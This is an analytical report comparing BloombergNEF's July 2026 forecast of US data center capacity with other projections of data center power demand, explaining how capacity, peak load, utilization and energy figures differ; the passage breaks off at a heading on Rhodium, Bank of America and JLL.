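# BloombergNEF's July 2026 US data center forecast compared with other power demand projections

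## Capacity, peak load and energy: what the forecasts measure

Data centers, which house the servers for cloud computing and artificial intelligence, have become the largest source of growth in US electricity demand. Utilities decide what to build partly based on forecasts of how much power data centers will need. The research firm BloombergNEF published a new forecast on 21 July 2026. Its public summary, *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), puts US data center capacity at 118 gigawatts (GW) in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. Data centers would by then account for about 20% of US electricity consumption, up from 5.9% today, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*.

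The 194 GW and 20% figures can't be compared directly with most other published numbers. The 194 GW is installed capacity, while utilities and grid operators mostly forecast peak load, which is lower, and government researchers mostly forecast the energy that data centers use in a year. The 20% is a ratio that also depends on a forecast of how much electricity everyone else in the country will use.

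A forecast's label doesn't reliably show which quantity it measures. BloombergNEF's *AI and the Power Grid*, published in December 2025, forecast 106 GW of "power demand" for 2035. The July summary gives 194 GW of "installed" capacity, but the quantity is evidently the same, because the firm calls 194 GW an 83% upward revision and it is 83% more than 106 GW.

### Three quantities

Installed capacity is the maximum power, in gigawatts, that existing data centers are designed to draw. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), distinguishes two kinds of installed capacity. A site's nameplate capacity is the computing load it can serve, and its interconnection capacity is the power its owner asks the utility to make available. Interconnection capacity is larger because it also covers cooling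 and a design margin.

Peak load is the most power that customers draw from a grid at one time. Like capacity, it is measured in gigawatts, so people confuse the two. Data centers rarely reach their design maximum because owners keep spare equipment in case something fails, chips seldom run at their rated power, and a new site can take years to fill with servers. The California Energy Commission's *Supporting Document for the 2025 IEPR Forecast* (2026) uses 67% of the capacity that developers request as the likely peak. That is the upper end of what Silicon Valley Power, a utility with long experience of data centers, has seen at its existing sites. The load that matters most to a grid operator is the load at the hour when the whole grid peaks, which is lower still because individual sites do not all peak at that hour.

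Annual consumption is the electricity that data centers use over a year, in terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is one billion kilowatt-hours.

*Predicting the Unpredictable*, a 2026 study by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues for ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, estimated that data centers in the region drew far less power at the grid's peak in 2025 than their installed capacity. The data centers, including cryptocurrency mines, had 10.2 GW of installed capacity, drew about 2.8 GW at the time of the grid's peak and used 25.2 TWh over the year. The load estimates rest on meter readings from 54 sites. Cryptocurrency mines, which can switch off when power is expensive, accounted for about half of the sum of the data centers' individual peak loads, so the gap between capacity and load at the grid's peak is probably wider than it would be for AI data centers alone.

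### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

Utilization links capacity to energy. It is annual consumption divided by what the installed capacity would use if it ran fully all year. A year has 8,760 hours, so 1 GW running flat out uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh. Hence:

annual consumption (TWh) = installed capacity (GW) × utilization × 8.76

One gigawatt of data center capacity uses about 5.3 TWh a year at 60% utilization and about 7.0 TWh, a third more, at 80%. With 194 GW, every ten percentage points of utilization add 170 TWh a year, close to the 192 TWh that Smith and colleagues estimate all US data centers used in 2024.

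Forecasters know least about utilization. Many of the high percentages in circulation are instead load factors, which are average load divided by peak load. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez et al., 2026) puts the load factor of data centers at 80–90%. A data center company paid for the study, but the figure seems sound, since the California Energy Commission found averages of 85–90% in its own meter data. A load factor doesn't account for capacity that a site never uses. In an August 2025 essay on the confusion between the two ratios, Tyler Norris gives the example of a data center whose peak load is only 80% of its rated capacity. With a load factor of 90%, its utilization is 80% × 90%, or 72%.

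The same multiplication with California's figures (67% × 85–90%) gives a utilization of 57–60%. The commission calls the 67% a "utilization factor", although it is the ratio of peak load to capacity and doesn't measure energy use. Smith and colleagues assume about 50% of interconnection capacity and concede that the real figure is not well documented. The Texas estimates imply 28%.

BloombergNEF's utilization figures have also changed between forecasts. *Power for AI*, by Kou and Limandibhratha, summarizes the firm's 2025 forecast, in which US capacity grows from almost 35 GW in 2024 to 78 GW in 2035 and average consumption grows from 16 to 49 gigawatt-hours per hour. Dividing average consumption by capacity gives a utilization of 46% in 2024 and 63% in 2035. By December 2025 the firm was assuming a rise from 59% to 69%, according to TechCrunch's *Data center energy demand forecasted to soar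 nearly 300% through 2035*. When utilization rises, energy use grows faster than capacity, so growth rates for the same data centers differ depending on the measure. In the forecast in *Power for AI*, capacity grows 2.2-fold and energy use threefold, while data centers' share of national demand grows about 2.5-fold, from 3.5% to 8.6%.

The formula can also convert energy into capacity, but the result again depends on the assumed utilization. Smith and colleagues forecast consumption of 649 TWh in 2030 and, at 50% utilization, translate it into 148 GW of interconnection capacity. At 70%, the same electricity would need 106 GW. Energy use can also rise without any increase in capacity. In one of their scenarios, AI servers run at higher load when answering users' requests and draw more power when idle, which raises consumption in 2030 to 782 TWh while capacity stays at 148 GW.

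### Levels and increases

Some forecasts give the total for a given year, while others give the increase from a base year. Comparing a total with an increase can make the lower forecast look like the higher one.

US utilities and other planning bodies expect more data center growth by 2030 than BloombergNEF does, even though BloombergNEF's figure of 118 GW is larger than their figure of about 90 GW. The 118 GW is total data center capacity in 2030, while the 90 GW is growth in peak load between 2025 and 2030. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) added up the planners' forecasts and found 166 GW of growth in peak load, including the 90 GW from data centers. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, BloombergNEF counted some 47 GW of US data center capacity at the end of 2025, so the firm is forecasting an increase of about 71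 GW in capacity. The increase in peak load would be smaller still.

Journalists also confuse the level of demand with its increase. Marshall (2025), in *Data center boom may need 36% more power than previously thought*, wrote that demand would surge "by 106 gigawatts by 2035". BloombergNEF expected demand to reach 106 GW in 2035, an increase of 66 GW from the 40 GW that TechCrunch gave as the starting point. The California Energy Commission avoids this confusion by reporting both figures. It forecasts that peak demand will grow by about 4.9 GW by 2040, from roughly 1 GW today to about 5.8 GW.

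### What counts as a data center's power

Servers use about 60% of the electricity in a modern data center, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*. Storage, networking equipment, cooling and other building systems use the rest, so a forecast for servers alone is far lower than one for whole sites.

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's independent energy statistics agency, projects in *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) that servers will consume between 446 and 818 TWh in 2050. It counts the electricity for cooling those servers separately, as part of commercial building cooling. The 446 TWh figure is therefore not directly comparable with Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh for 2030, which covers entire facilities and a date twenty years earlier.

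Capacity figures have the same problem. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body funded by the power industry, expects between 56 and 132 GW in 2030, but *Powering Intelligence* specifies that this is "nominal IT capacity", which covers the computing equipment without its cooling. The ratio of the whole building's energy use to that of the computing equipment is called power usage effectiveness. At a ratio of 1.3, for instance, a site draws 1.3 GW for every gigawatt that its computing equipment draws.

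Forecasters also differ on whether to count cryptocurrency mines, which EPRI includes and Berkeley Lab excludes. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) puts the grid power supplied to data centers in 2025 at about 64.4 GW, including mines, so that figure is a bad starting point for any forecast that excludes them.

BloombergNEF's 194 GW includes data centers with their own gas turbines, which can use electricity that never passes through a utility's meter. The firm estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in one year. If that rate does not improve, developers will have to build 48 GW of on-site gas plants by 2035 to meet the firm's base case, its main scenario. Capacity has to grow by about 147 GW from its level at the end of 2025, and ten years of grid connections at 10 GW a year would supply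 100 GW of that.

A forecast of grid load could therefore leave out up to a quarter of the 194 GW without either forecast being wrong. The actual share is hard to estimate because BloombergNEF expects most data centers to have a grid connection, and many developers plan to rely on their gas plants only until they are connected, as Latitude Media reported. EPRI's estimates count demand wherever the power comes from, according to its *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026).

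### Shares of national electricity

BloombergNEF's 20% figure for 2035 is data center electricity consumption divided by total consumption, which also includes homes, factories, offices and electric cars. At that share, all other consumption is four times that of data centers. If other demand grows more slowly than BloombergNEF assumed, the share will be higher than forecast even if data centers use only as much electricity as predicted.

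Berkeley Lab's figures allow a rough test of how much this matters. Smith and colleagues put data centers at 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, using a national total from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the continent's power system. That total implies that consumption outside data centers will grow by 926 TWh, or 24%, between 2024 and 2030, about 3.6% a year. Recent growth has been much slower. US electricity demand rose 2% in 2025 and data centers contributed around half of the increase, according to IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, so other demand grew by only about 1%. If it kept growing at 1% a year, Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh would be 13.6% of the total in 2030, or 14.3% if it didn't grow at all.

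Total US electricity demand also depends on data center demand. EPRI projects that the total will grow between 2% and 3.6% a year, depending on the data center scenario. A higher data center forecast therefore raises the total too, so data centers' share of it rises by a smaller percentage than their consumption does.

Data centers' share also depends on which total it is measured against. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that data centers made up 3.3% of peak demand on the ERCOT grid in 2025, based on the average of the monthly peaks, but 5.2% of its energy. The EIA's figure of 7% for servers in 2025 is a share of commercial-sector electricity, which excludes homes and factories.

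### Five kinds of forecast

Forecasters arrive at their numbers in five main ways, and the method tends to determine the unit.

- Forecasts from project lists, such as those of BloombergNEF and EPRI, start from the data centers that developers have announced or begun to build, allow for delays and cancellations, and produce a figure for capacity.
- Grid operators such as ERCOT, or PJM in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, forecast the peak load of a whole region so that they can plan power lines and reserves.
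- Utilities forecast the load in their own territories, largely from the requests of prospective customers, and analysts such as Wilson and colleagues add the results up into a national figure.
- Forecasts from chip and server shipments, such as Berkeley Lab's, multiply the equipment that manufacturers are likely to sell by the power each piece draws, and produce annual consumption.
- Energy-system models, such as the EIA's, simulate supply and demand across the economy over decades, with data centers as one use of electricity among many.

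Forecasters who use one method often borrow from another. Rosenberg and colleagues started from a list of projects in Texas, but for years after 2027 they used the national capacity growth forecast by Berkeley Lab, the International Energy Agency and BloombergNEF, so agreement between their long-term results and those forecasts is weak evidence that either is right.

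## BloombergNEF's July 2026 forecast

BloombergNEF builds its US forecast from a list of individual data center projects. It sells the full report to clients and publishes only a summary, so outsiders can follow the main steps but can't reproduce the result.

### From a project list to a forecast

BloombergNEF tracks US data centers that are already running and those that companies have announced. The December 2025 edition sorted the planned sites, which make up the project pipeline, into three stages (under construction, committed and early-stage), according to Utility Dive (2025).

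To estimate when each project will open, the analysts need to know how long development takes. In 2025, Kou and Limandibhratha put the average at about seven years: 4.8 years to secure land, power and permits, and 2.4 years to build. In July 2026, BloombergNEF gave separate averages of 5.3 years for hyperscalers (Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon Web Services) and 8.4 years for other developers. Most of the difference arises before construction, which hyperscalers start after 3 years and other developers after 5.7. Construction then takes 2.3 and 2.7 years, respectively.

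Based on these averages, a typical hyperscaler project that opens by the end of 2030 must have begun preconstruction by about September 2025, and a typical project from another developer by mid-2022. Most of the growth that BloombergNEF expects by 2030 must therefore come from projects that were already well advanced in July 2026 or that are moving faster than average.

The cut-offs for the end of 2035 are much later, in the summer of 2027 for most developers and the autumn of 2030 for hyperscalers. Some of the data centers that will be running in 2035 probably haven't been announced yet. BloombergNEF's summary doesn't mention an allowance for them. Without one, a forecast built this way will tend to rise from one edition to the next as companies announce more projects.

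Some projects are never finished, so the firm also estimates how much of the pipeline will open. Co-author Mark Daly told Latitude Media that it uses historic build rates to do this. He conceded that these could be "too generous" now that developers face more competition for labor and equipment, long waits for grid connections and local opposition.

The public summary doesn't give the build rates, although they may matter more than anything else in the forecast. A list of proposals can shrink by more than half. Ohio Power's prospective demand fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW after it introduced a tariff that made large customers commit money, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). BloombergNEF's pipeline might not shrink by the same proportion, because requests to a utility can cost very little and are probably more speculative than the projects BloombergNEF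 tracks.

Limits on energy supply also lower the forecast. BloombergNEF cites them as the reason its base case is lower than a second scenario, which it derived from expected AI chip sales. It is unclear how BloombergNEF applies these limits, but it evidently doesn't cap growth at the grid's fastest past rate, because the base case exceeds that rate.

| Step | In BloombergNEF's public summary | Not in the public summary |
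|---|---|---|
| List the projects | Growth of the pipeline since December 2025; some facts about the 100 largest projects | The list itself and the size of the whole pipeline |
| Estimate opening dates | Average development times for hyperscalers and others | Dates for individual projects |
| Allow for failures | A warning about inexperienced developers | The share of projects expected to open, by stage |
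| Allow for energy limits | The most demand the grid has connected in a year; the on-site gas needed | How the limits change the forecast |
| Convert capacity to energy | Nothing beyond a remark that utilization differs by workload | Utilization and total US consumption |

### The base case

The base case covers development that BloombergNEF considers likely to happen, according to Utility Dive (2026). Installed capacity grows from just over 47 GW at the end of 2025 to 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. This growth is roughly linear, at about 14 GW a year up to 2030 and 15 GW a year after that. The annual growth rate therefore halves, from about 20% in the first five years to about 10% in the second five.

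Data centers' share of US electricity consumption rises from 5.9% today to around 12% in 2030 and 20% in 2035, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026). The shares are higher in Virginia and Texas.

BloombergNEF also split the forecast by type of developer for the first time. It projects 57 GW for hyperscalers in 2035 and 138 GW for other companies. These sum to 195 GW, not the total of 194 GW, because of rounding. The firm expects hyperscaler capacity to triple over the decade and other capacity to nearly quintuple. Those growth rates imply that hyperscalers have about 19 GW today and other companies about 28 GW, which matches the current total of 47 GW.

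About three quarters of the growth to 2035 (110 GW) would thus come from companies outside the big four, which take three years longer than the big four to develop a site. Hyperscalers won't necessarily use a smaller share of the country's computing power, because the split is by developer, and developers can lease their data centers to hyperscalers.

### From 78 GW to 194 GW in 15 months

BloombergNEF has raised its 2035 figure twice since April 2025.

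| Published | Installed capacity in 2030 | Installed capacity in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | not in the public summary | 78 GW |
| December 2025 | about 78 GW (derived) | 106 GW |
| July 2026 | 118 GW | 194 GW |

BloombergNEF describes its July figure of 118 GW for 2030 as a 52% upward revision, which implies a December figure of about 78 GW. The December and July revisions each brought the projected buildout forward by about five years. In December, the firm expected the US to reach in 2030 the level it had forecast for 2035 in April. By July, its figure for 2030 was higher than its December figure for 2035.

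The first increase, of 28 GW, came mainly from early-stage projects. BloombergNEF reported that it had added nearly 150 projects to its tracker in a year and that nearly a quarter of them were larger than 500 MW, more than double the previous year's share. Projects took seven years on average, so new ones mostly affected the last years of the forecast, according to the report, as quoted by TechCrunch. Even after this increase, Marshall described BloombergNEF as more conservative than the federal government and other analysts.

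The second increase, of 88 GW, was three times as large. BloombergNEF says the biggest reason was growth in the pipeline, as developers had announced another 101 GW since December. Much of this growth came from larger projects. BloombergNEF analyst Nathalie Limandibhratha told Utility Dive that the firm had considered a 1 GW project large a year earlier, but the pipeline now contained more than 70 projects of at least that size, some as large as 10 GW. One 10 GW campus would account for 7% of the capacity that the firm expects to open between 2025 and 2035, so decisions about a few sites can noticeably change the national total.

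Two changes besides the newly announced capacity raised BloombergNEF's forecast. The firm had underestimated capacity at the end of 2025 by about 6.5 GW, so the new forecast starts from a higher level. It also found that development times were getting shorter, which moves some older projects from the late 2030s to before 2035. Dividing 88 by 101 therefore does not show that BloombergNEF expects 87% of the newly announced capacity to open by 2035.

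The higher starting level explains only a small part of the increase. If it carries through to 2035 unchanged, about 81 GW of the increase remains unexplained. Either BloombergNEF expects most of the newly announced capacity to open within ten years, or shorter development times have brought forward a lot of older capacity. The public figures don't show which. The first explanation would be surprising, since most of the capacity added to the pipeline belongs to developers other than hyperscalers. If such a developer began work on a site in July 2026 and took the average time, it would finish at the end of 2034, and a delay of more than a year would push the opening past 2035.

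The increase of about 40 GW in the 2030 forecast is harder to explain. BloombergNEF again pointed mainly to the pipeline, but by its own averages, even a hyperscaler that began preconstruction work in 2026 wouldn't open the site until 2031. Companies may announce a project only after spending years securing land and power, in which case much of the 101 GW was further along than its announcement dates suggest. Large campuses can also open in stages, with the first buildings running years before the last. Both explanations are plausible, but BloombergNEF doesn't say in its summary how much of the increase each would explain.

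### The utilization implied by the 20% share

BloombergNEF's July summary gives capacity in gigawatts but not the electricity that capacity would use. That electricity use, and the utilization it implies, can be estimated from the 20% share and a figure for total US consumption in 2035. The estimates below are derived from the firm's published numbers but are not its own.

The firm's April 2025 forecast supplies a total. Kou and Limandibhratha expected data centers to use an average of 49 gigawatt-hours per hour in 2035, or 429 TWh over the year, and put this at 8.6% of US demand. Total demand would therefore be about 5,000 TWh. With that total:

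- data center consumption = 20% × 5,000 TWh = 1,000 TWh
- consumption if 194 GW ran fully all year = 194 × 8.76 = 1,699 TWh
- utilization = 1,000 ÷ 1,699 = 59%

This is probably too low. The total of 5,000 TWh dates from when BloombergNEF expected data centers to use 429 TWh. If they use more than twice as much, total consumption should be higher too. If the firm still expects all other consumption to be about 4,560 TWh, data centers would have to use a quarter of that amount, or 1,140 TWh, to make up 20% of the total. Total consumption would then be 5,700 TWh.

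| | 2025 | 2035, total unchanged since April 2025 | 2035, other consumption unchanged since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | 47 GW | 194 GW | 194 GW |
| Share of US consumption | 5.9% | 20% | 20% |
| Total US consumption (assumed) | 4,200 TWh | 5,000 TWh | 5,700 TWh |
| Data center consumption (derived) | 248 TWh | 1,000 TWh | 1,140 TWh |
| Utilization (derived) | 60% | 59% | 67% |

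The 2025 total comes from Berkeley Lab's figures for 2024 and the 2% growth that the International Energy Agency reported for 2025.

The implied utilization is thus roughly 60% today and between 59% and 67% in 2035. The upper end is more likely because the published shares imply that BloombergNEF expects utilization to rise between 2030 and 2035. Over that period, capacity grows by 64% and data centers' share of consumption rises from 12% to 20%. If utilization stayed constant and other consumption didn't grow, the share would reach only 18.3% in 2035, and any growth in other consumption would make it smaller.

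This fits BloombergNEF's December assumption that utilization would rise from 59% to 69%, partly because AI work uses capacity more fully than other computing. At the time, the firm expected AI to take up close to 40% of capacity in 2035, up from roughly 12%, according to Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* (2025). The July summary puts AI at more than half of capacity, and this larger share should, if anything, raise utilization.

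The 194 GW converts to about 1,000 TWh a year at 59% and 1,140 TWh at 67%, so an energy estimate based on it should be given as a range.

### Where the power would come from

BloombergNEF's base case adds 147 GW by 2035. The grid would connect only 100 GW of that at its record pace of 10 GW a year, so the forecast depends on about 48 GW of on-site gas.

The 48 GW is the new on-site gas capacity that the base case requires, not a prediction of what developers will build. If they build less and the grid doesn't connect data centers faster, capacity in 2035 will fall short of 194 GW. With no new on-site gas, it would be about 147 GW (the existing 47 GW plus 100 GW of grid connections).

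At the record rate, about 48 GW of data centers would still lack a grid connection at the end of 2035, even if developers run their gas plants only until the grid reaches them, as many intend. A site that switches to the grid in 2032 would use part of that year's 10 GW of new connections, leaving less for new sites. The other three quarters of the 194 GW would be connected, which is consistent with BloombergNEF's expectation that most data centers will have a grid connection.

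Tom's Hardware, reporting on the same forecast, gave a lower record for capacity connected in a year, 7.1 GW, and wrote that this pace would leave a shortfall of 19 GW in 2035 even after on-site gas. Ten years at 7.1 GW would connect 71 GW and leave 76 GW for other sources. A shortfall of 19 GW would then mean that BloombergNEF expects developers to build about 57 GW of on-site gas. BloombergNEF's own summary, which gives the record as 10 GW, is the better authority, but the lower figure may come from a different measure in the full report. Using the lower figure raises the amount of on-site power needed by more than half.

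All these calculations equate a gigawatt of gas plant capacity with a gigawatt of data center capacity. Data centers rarely draw their full capacity, so a smaller plant might be enough. But a site with no grid connection needs spare generators in case one fails.

In July 2026, BloombergNEF counted 124 GW of announced on-site gas plants but could match only 56%, or about 69 GW, to a target start-up date. Meeting the base case would take 39% of all the announced capacity, or 69% of the capacity with a start-up date. At a grid rate of 7.1 GW a year, it would take 76 GW, more than all the dated plants combined.

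By July, developers had shown little sign that they could build on this scale. Latitude Media reported that only a small share of the 124 GW was under construction and that most projects hadn't disclosed their equipment suppliers. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis was the only off-grid data center completed by then. Performance problems had been reported at two other sites with advanced gas projects, Stargate Abilene and Colossus 1, after they switched on, so BloombergNEF suggested that some capacity may take longer to reach full output.

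Construction has since picked up. In a separate count by the tracking service Cleanview, announced on-site capacity rose from about 90 GW in June 2026 to more than 100 GW in October (Thomas, 2026, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW of Their Own*). Over the same months, capacity in operation nearly doubled and capacity under construction roughly quadrupled.

These multiples start from a low base. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review put announced capacity at more than 115 GW as of October, with only a small fraction under construction or operating. The low level of construction in 2026 doesn't rule out reaching 48 GW, but developers would have to finish an average of about 5 GW a year over the nine years left.

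### First-time developers

Companies that have never built a data center are developing 52 of the 100 largest US projects. Those 52 have a combined capacity of 87 GW, an average of about 1.7 GW each. BloombergNEF says the companies' inexperience may not lead to cancellations but does raise the risk that projects have problems.

Experienced companies are also attempting much larger sites than before. BloombergNEF divided the size of each of the 100 largest projects by that of the largest project its developer had previously delivered. The median ratio rose from 2.1 in early 2015 to 8.7 in late 2025.

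The main reason to doubt the historic build rates is that they describe how often developers completed projects when the projects were smaller and more of the developers had built one before. It is unknown whether the same rates hold for first-time developers of gigawatt sites, because hardly anyone has finished such a site.

State bans are a risk that past completion rates wouldn't reflect either. By July 2026, 15 state legislatures had considered bills to temporarily ban data center construction, Latitude Media reported. Nearly half of those bills had failed, but New York's governor had just imposed the first statewide moratorium, which can last up to a year.

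However, capacity at the end of 2025 was 16% higher than BloombergNEF had forecast, so its last known error was an underestimate. Hyperscalers could spend a combined $700 billion in 2026, which gives developers a strong incentive to finish their projects. BloombergNEF also found that the type of developer has mattered most before construction, and that the risk has historically narrowed once construction starts. It named West Texas as a market where this pattern may be changing.

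The 87 GW is the announced size of the projects, and BloombergNEF has presumably already assumed that some of them will fail or open after 2035, so it can't simply be subtracted from the forecast. The 2035 figure is much more sensitive to how many projects fail than to ordinary delays. The base case adds about 15 GW a year in the early 2030s, so delaying every project by a year would lower 2035 capacity by about 15 GW. If companies other than hyperscalers completed only half of the growth that BloombergNEF expects from them, 2035 capacity would be 55 GW below the base case, at about 139 GW, which is still well above the December forecast of 106 GW.

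### The November 2026 report

On 11 November 2026, BloombergNEF published *Powering the Data Center Boom*, a study commissioned by Bloomberg Philanthropies on grid-connection policy in 17 markets. Its headline findings include no new forecast of US capacity, so the July figures of 118 GW and 194 GW remain current.

BloombergNEF now expects data centers worldwide to use 2,354 TWh in 2035, about four times as much as today and 7% of global electricity consumption. Its 2025 forecast for 2035 was 1,200 TWh, according to Kou and Limandibhratha, so the forecast has almost doubled.

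The US forecast has risen even faster. BloombergNEF previously expected US data centers to use 429 TWh in 2035, which was 36% of its global forecast at the time. The 1,000 to 1,140 TWh derived above would be 42% to 48% of its new global forecast. This comparison is rough because the US estimate is based on the July forecast and the global one was published in November, and BloombergNEF may have used different assumptions for each.

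BloombergNEF's count of proposed on-site gas plants has also risen, to 181 GW at data centers worldwide, including 165 GW in the US, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). The US figure is a third higher than July's 124 GW and well above the other counts from the same autumn. BloombergNEF treats it as an indication of potential scale, not a forecast of construction. The 48 GW required in the base case is now 29% of the US capacity developers have announced, but the announcements alone don't make that amount more likely to be built.

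If developers built all of the US plants, the plants would emit the equivalent of 345 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. BloombergNEF estimates that US emissions would rise by an amount equal to 10% of the power sector's 2025 total. It also warns that plants intended as a stopgap may keep running after the data centers connect to the grid, because by then it may be cheaper to use them than to shut them down. Those data centers would then buy less electricity from the grid than their capacity suggests.

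The on-site gas calculation depends on the grid connecting no more than 10 GW a year, and governments and utilities are trying to speed up connections. Many now require applicants to show that a project is mature or to put money at risk. The report finds that it is too early to tell whether most of these policies shorten the wait. Requiring financial commitments has the best record, but the clearest result so far, at Ohio Power, was fewer applicants.

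## Other analysts' forecasts from project lists and investment plans

EPRI also forecasts from a list of projects, and it publishes the completion rates that are missing from BloombergNEF's summary. Its February 2026 report uses state-level data on sites that are operating, under construction or announced. EPRI groups the unfinished sites by stage and sets three scenarios, which differ in how much of each group opens by 2030.

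| EPRI scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | most | 25% | none | 9% |
| Medium | all | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | all | all | 30% | 17% |

EPRI's three scenarios put US data center electricity use at roughly 380 to 790 TWh in 2030, up from 177–192 TWh in 2024. Capacity ranges from 56 to 132 GW. All three scenarios use the same list of projects, so the 76 GW gap comes from different assumptions about how many projects developers finish and how quickly.

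BloombergNEF's 118 GW is toward the top of this range. EPRI's gigawatt figures exclude cooling, so shares of national electricity are easier to compare. BloombergNEF's share of 12% is just below the share in EPRI's medium scenario. A share of that size would require every project on EPRI's list that is now under construction and well over half of those in advanced planning.

*Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026) cites a finding by the research firm Sightline Climate that about a third of the data centers due to open in 2026 may be late or never open. EPRI's Thomas Wilson told Marshall that there was "a lot of uncertainty about how much of this actually gets completed". But a site due in 2026 can open three years late and still count toward demand in 2030, so Sightline's finding matters more for forecasts of the next year or two than for EPRI's.

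EPRI's slides in *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI* (Scott 2026) give 45 GW for its low scenario and 94 GW for its high one. These figures are close to average load (790 TWh spread over a year is 90 GW), so the 94 GW figure does not mean that EPRI lowered its high scenario from 132 GW. Comparing 94 GW with BloombergNEF's 118 GW would wrongly suggest that BloombergNEF's forecast is above EPRI's highest case.

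### EPRI's 60% increase

EPRI describes its new range as about 60% higher than its 2024 estimates. In May 2024, it expected data centers to use 4.6% to 9.1% of US electricity in 2030, and in October its *Powering Data Centers* (2024) raised the range to 5% to 11%.

The 60% figure is consistent with the October range. EPRI started from an estimate that data centers used about 4% of US electricity in 2023, or about 160 TWh, and assumed growth of 6%, 12% or 18% a year. After seven years, their use would reach roughly 240 TWh at the lowest rate and 510 TWh at the highest. The new range of 380 to 790 TWh is 55% to 58% higher.

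EPRI attributes the increase mainly to the surge in announced projects and construction over the previous 18 months. But it built the October 2024 scenarios from growth rates it chose, which were slower than the recent trend, rather than from projects, and it warned readers not to treat the results as forecasts. Part of the 60% increase may therefore come from the change of method, though EPRI doesn't say how much.

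EPRI's forecast stops at 2030, five years before BloombergNEF's, because EPRI thinks demand after 2030 will depend largely on unannounced projects.

### 451 Research and its parent company

451 Research, a research group within S&P Global, has also raised its forecast sharply. In June 2025 it expected US data centers to need 117.1 GW of grid power in 2030, almost the same as BloombergNEF's forecast for total capacity a year later. S&P Global's *Data center grid-power demand to rise 22% in 2025* (2025) reported that the forecast had risen to 134.4 GW by September 2025. The April 2026 edition has 183.2 GW, according to S&P Global, which is 56% more than in June 2025. This is evidently the "over 180 GW" forecast that BloombergNEF's analysts compared with their own, which is 65 GW lower.

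The 183.2 GW covers power for hyperscale, leased and crypto-mining data centers, including their cooling and lighting. The September edition left out enterprise data centers, which companies other than the technology giants own and run for themselves, and the April edition appears to do the same. Since the series measures grid power, it presumably also leaves out electricity that data centers generate on site.

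That last point makes the forecast hard to believe as a prediction of how much data center capacity will be running. Grid supply to data centers would have to grow from 64.4 GW in 2025 to 183.2 GW in 2030, or about 24 GW a year, while BloombergNEF puts the record for new grid connections at 10 GW a year. S&P Global's *The AI Revolution's Power Problem* (2026) itself identifies grid connections as the main constraint on growth. The 183.2 GW figure makes more sense as an estimate of how much power data center owners will want. Chris Taylor, who runs the battery developer GridStor and would profit from high demand, told S&P Global that he expects the actual figure to be lower than the estimate.

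451 Research's energy forecast is older than the 183.2 GW forecast in its April edition. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* gives a base forecast of 728 TWh in 2030, about twice the 2025 level. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *2026 US Data Centers and Energy* (2026), described the report as newly released in January 2026. The 728 TWh and the 183.2 GW therefore come from different forecasts. Pairing them would imply a utilization of only 45%, whereas the September edition's 134.4 GW gives about 62%. BloombergNEF's 118 GW would use about 620 TWh at 60% utilization, so its forecast is below 451 Research's in energy as well as in gigawatts.

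The name "base" may mislead readers, because the US base forecast is probably the same forecast as a "low-end case" from 451 Research. In that case, which Grama (2025) reported in November 2025, North American data centers use 755 TWh in 2030. The US base forecast is about 95% of the North American low-end figure in both 2025 and 2030.

S&P Global's *Data center power demand to more than double by 2030* (2026) gives a third US series, with 62.2 GW of capacity in March 2026 and a projected 151.7 GW by 2030, 34 GW above BloombergNEF's forecast. This series seems to include enterprise sites, yet its 2030 figure is lower than the 183.2 GW projection. Cooling could explain the difference in 2030, when the higher figure is 1.2 times the lower, but not why the two series start from nearly the same level.

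### Two S&P Global figures for Texas

S&P Global's forecasts differ most for Texas. 451 Research expects data centers there to need 13.5 GW of grid power in 2026, up from about 9.9 GW in 2025. The company's *US Grid Outlook 2026*, published in July 2026, puts data center demand in the ERCOT region at 2.2 GW in 2025, 4 GW in 2026 and 8 GW in 2030, which is still below 451 Research's figure for 2025.

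The two figures probably differ because 451 Research's 9.9 GW is close to installed capacity, while the 2.2 GW is close to actual load. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated similar values for the ERCOT region in 2025, with 10.2 GW of capacity and 2.8 GW of load at the grid's peak. Geography explains little of the difference, since ERCOT covers most of Texas.

Cryptocurrency mines probably widen the gap. 451 Research counts them and says that they and leased sites are the main source of data center demand in Texas. If the *US Grid Outlook* excludes them, that would also lower its figure. S&P Global doesn't define the 2.2 GW, so this explanation is an inference from the sizes of the numbers.

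A fourth S&P Global forecast may not measure total demand either. In August 2026, the company's energy analysts presented a "house view" in which data center demand rises from about 100 TWh to about 700 TWh by 2035, according to S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026). Demand could be as low as 400 TWh, or exceed 1,000 TWh if it grows as utilities project. BloombergNEF's forecast for 2035, an estimated 1,000 to 1,140 TWh, would be near or above the top of that range. But the starting level of 100 TWh is about half of Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2024 and little more than a quarter of 451 Research's figure for 2025, so the house view may count only growth since some earlier year.

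### Rhodium, Bank of America and JLL

Three other forecasters reached their 2030 figures without publishing a count of projects.

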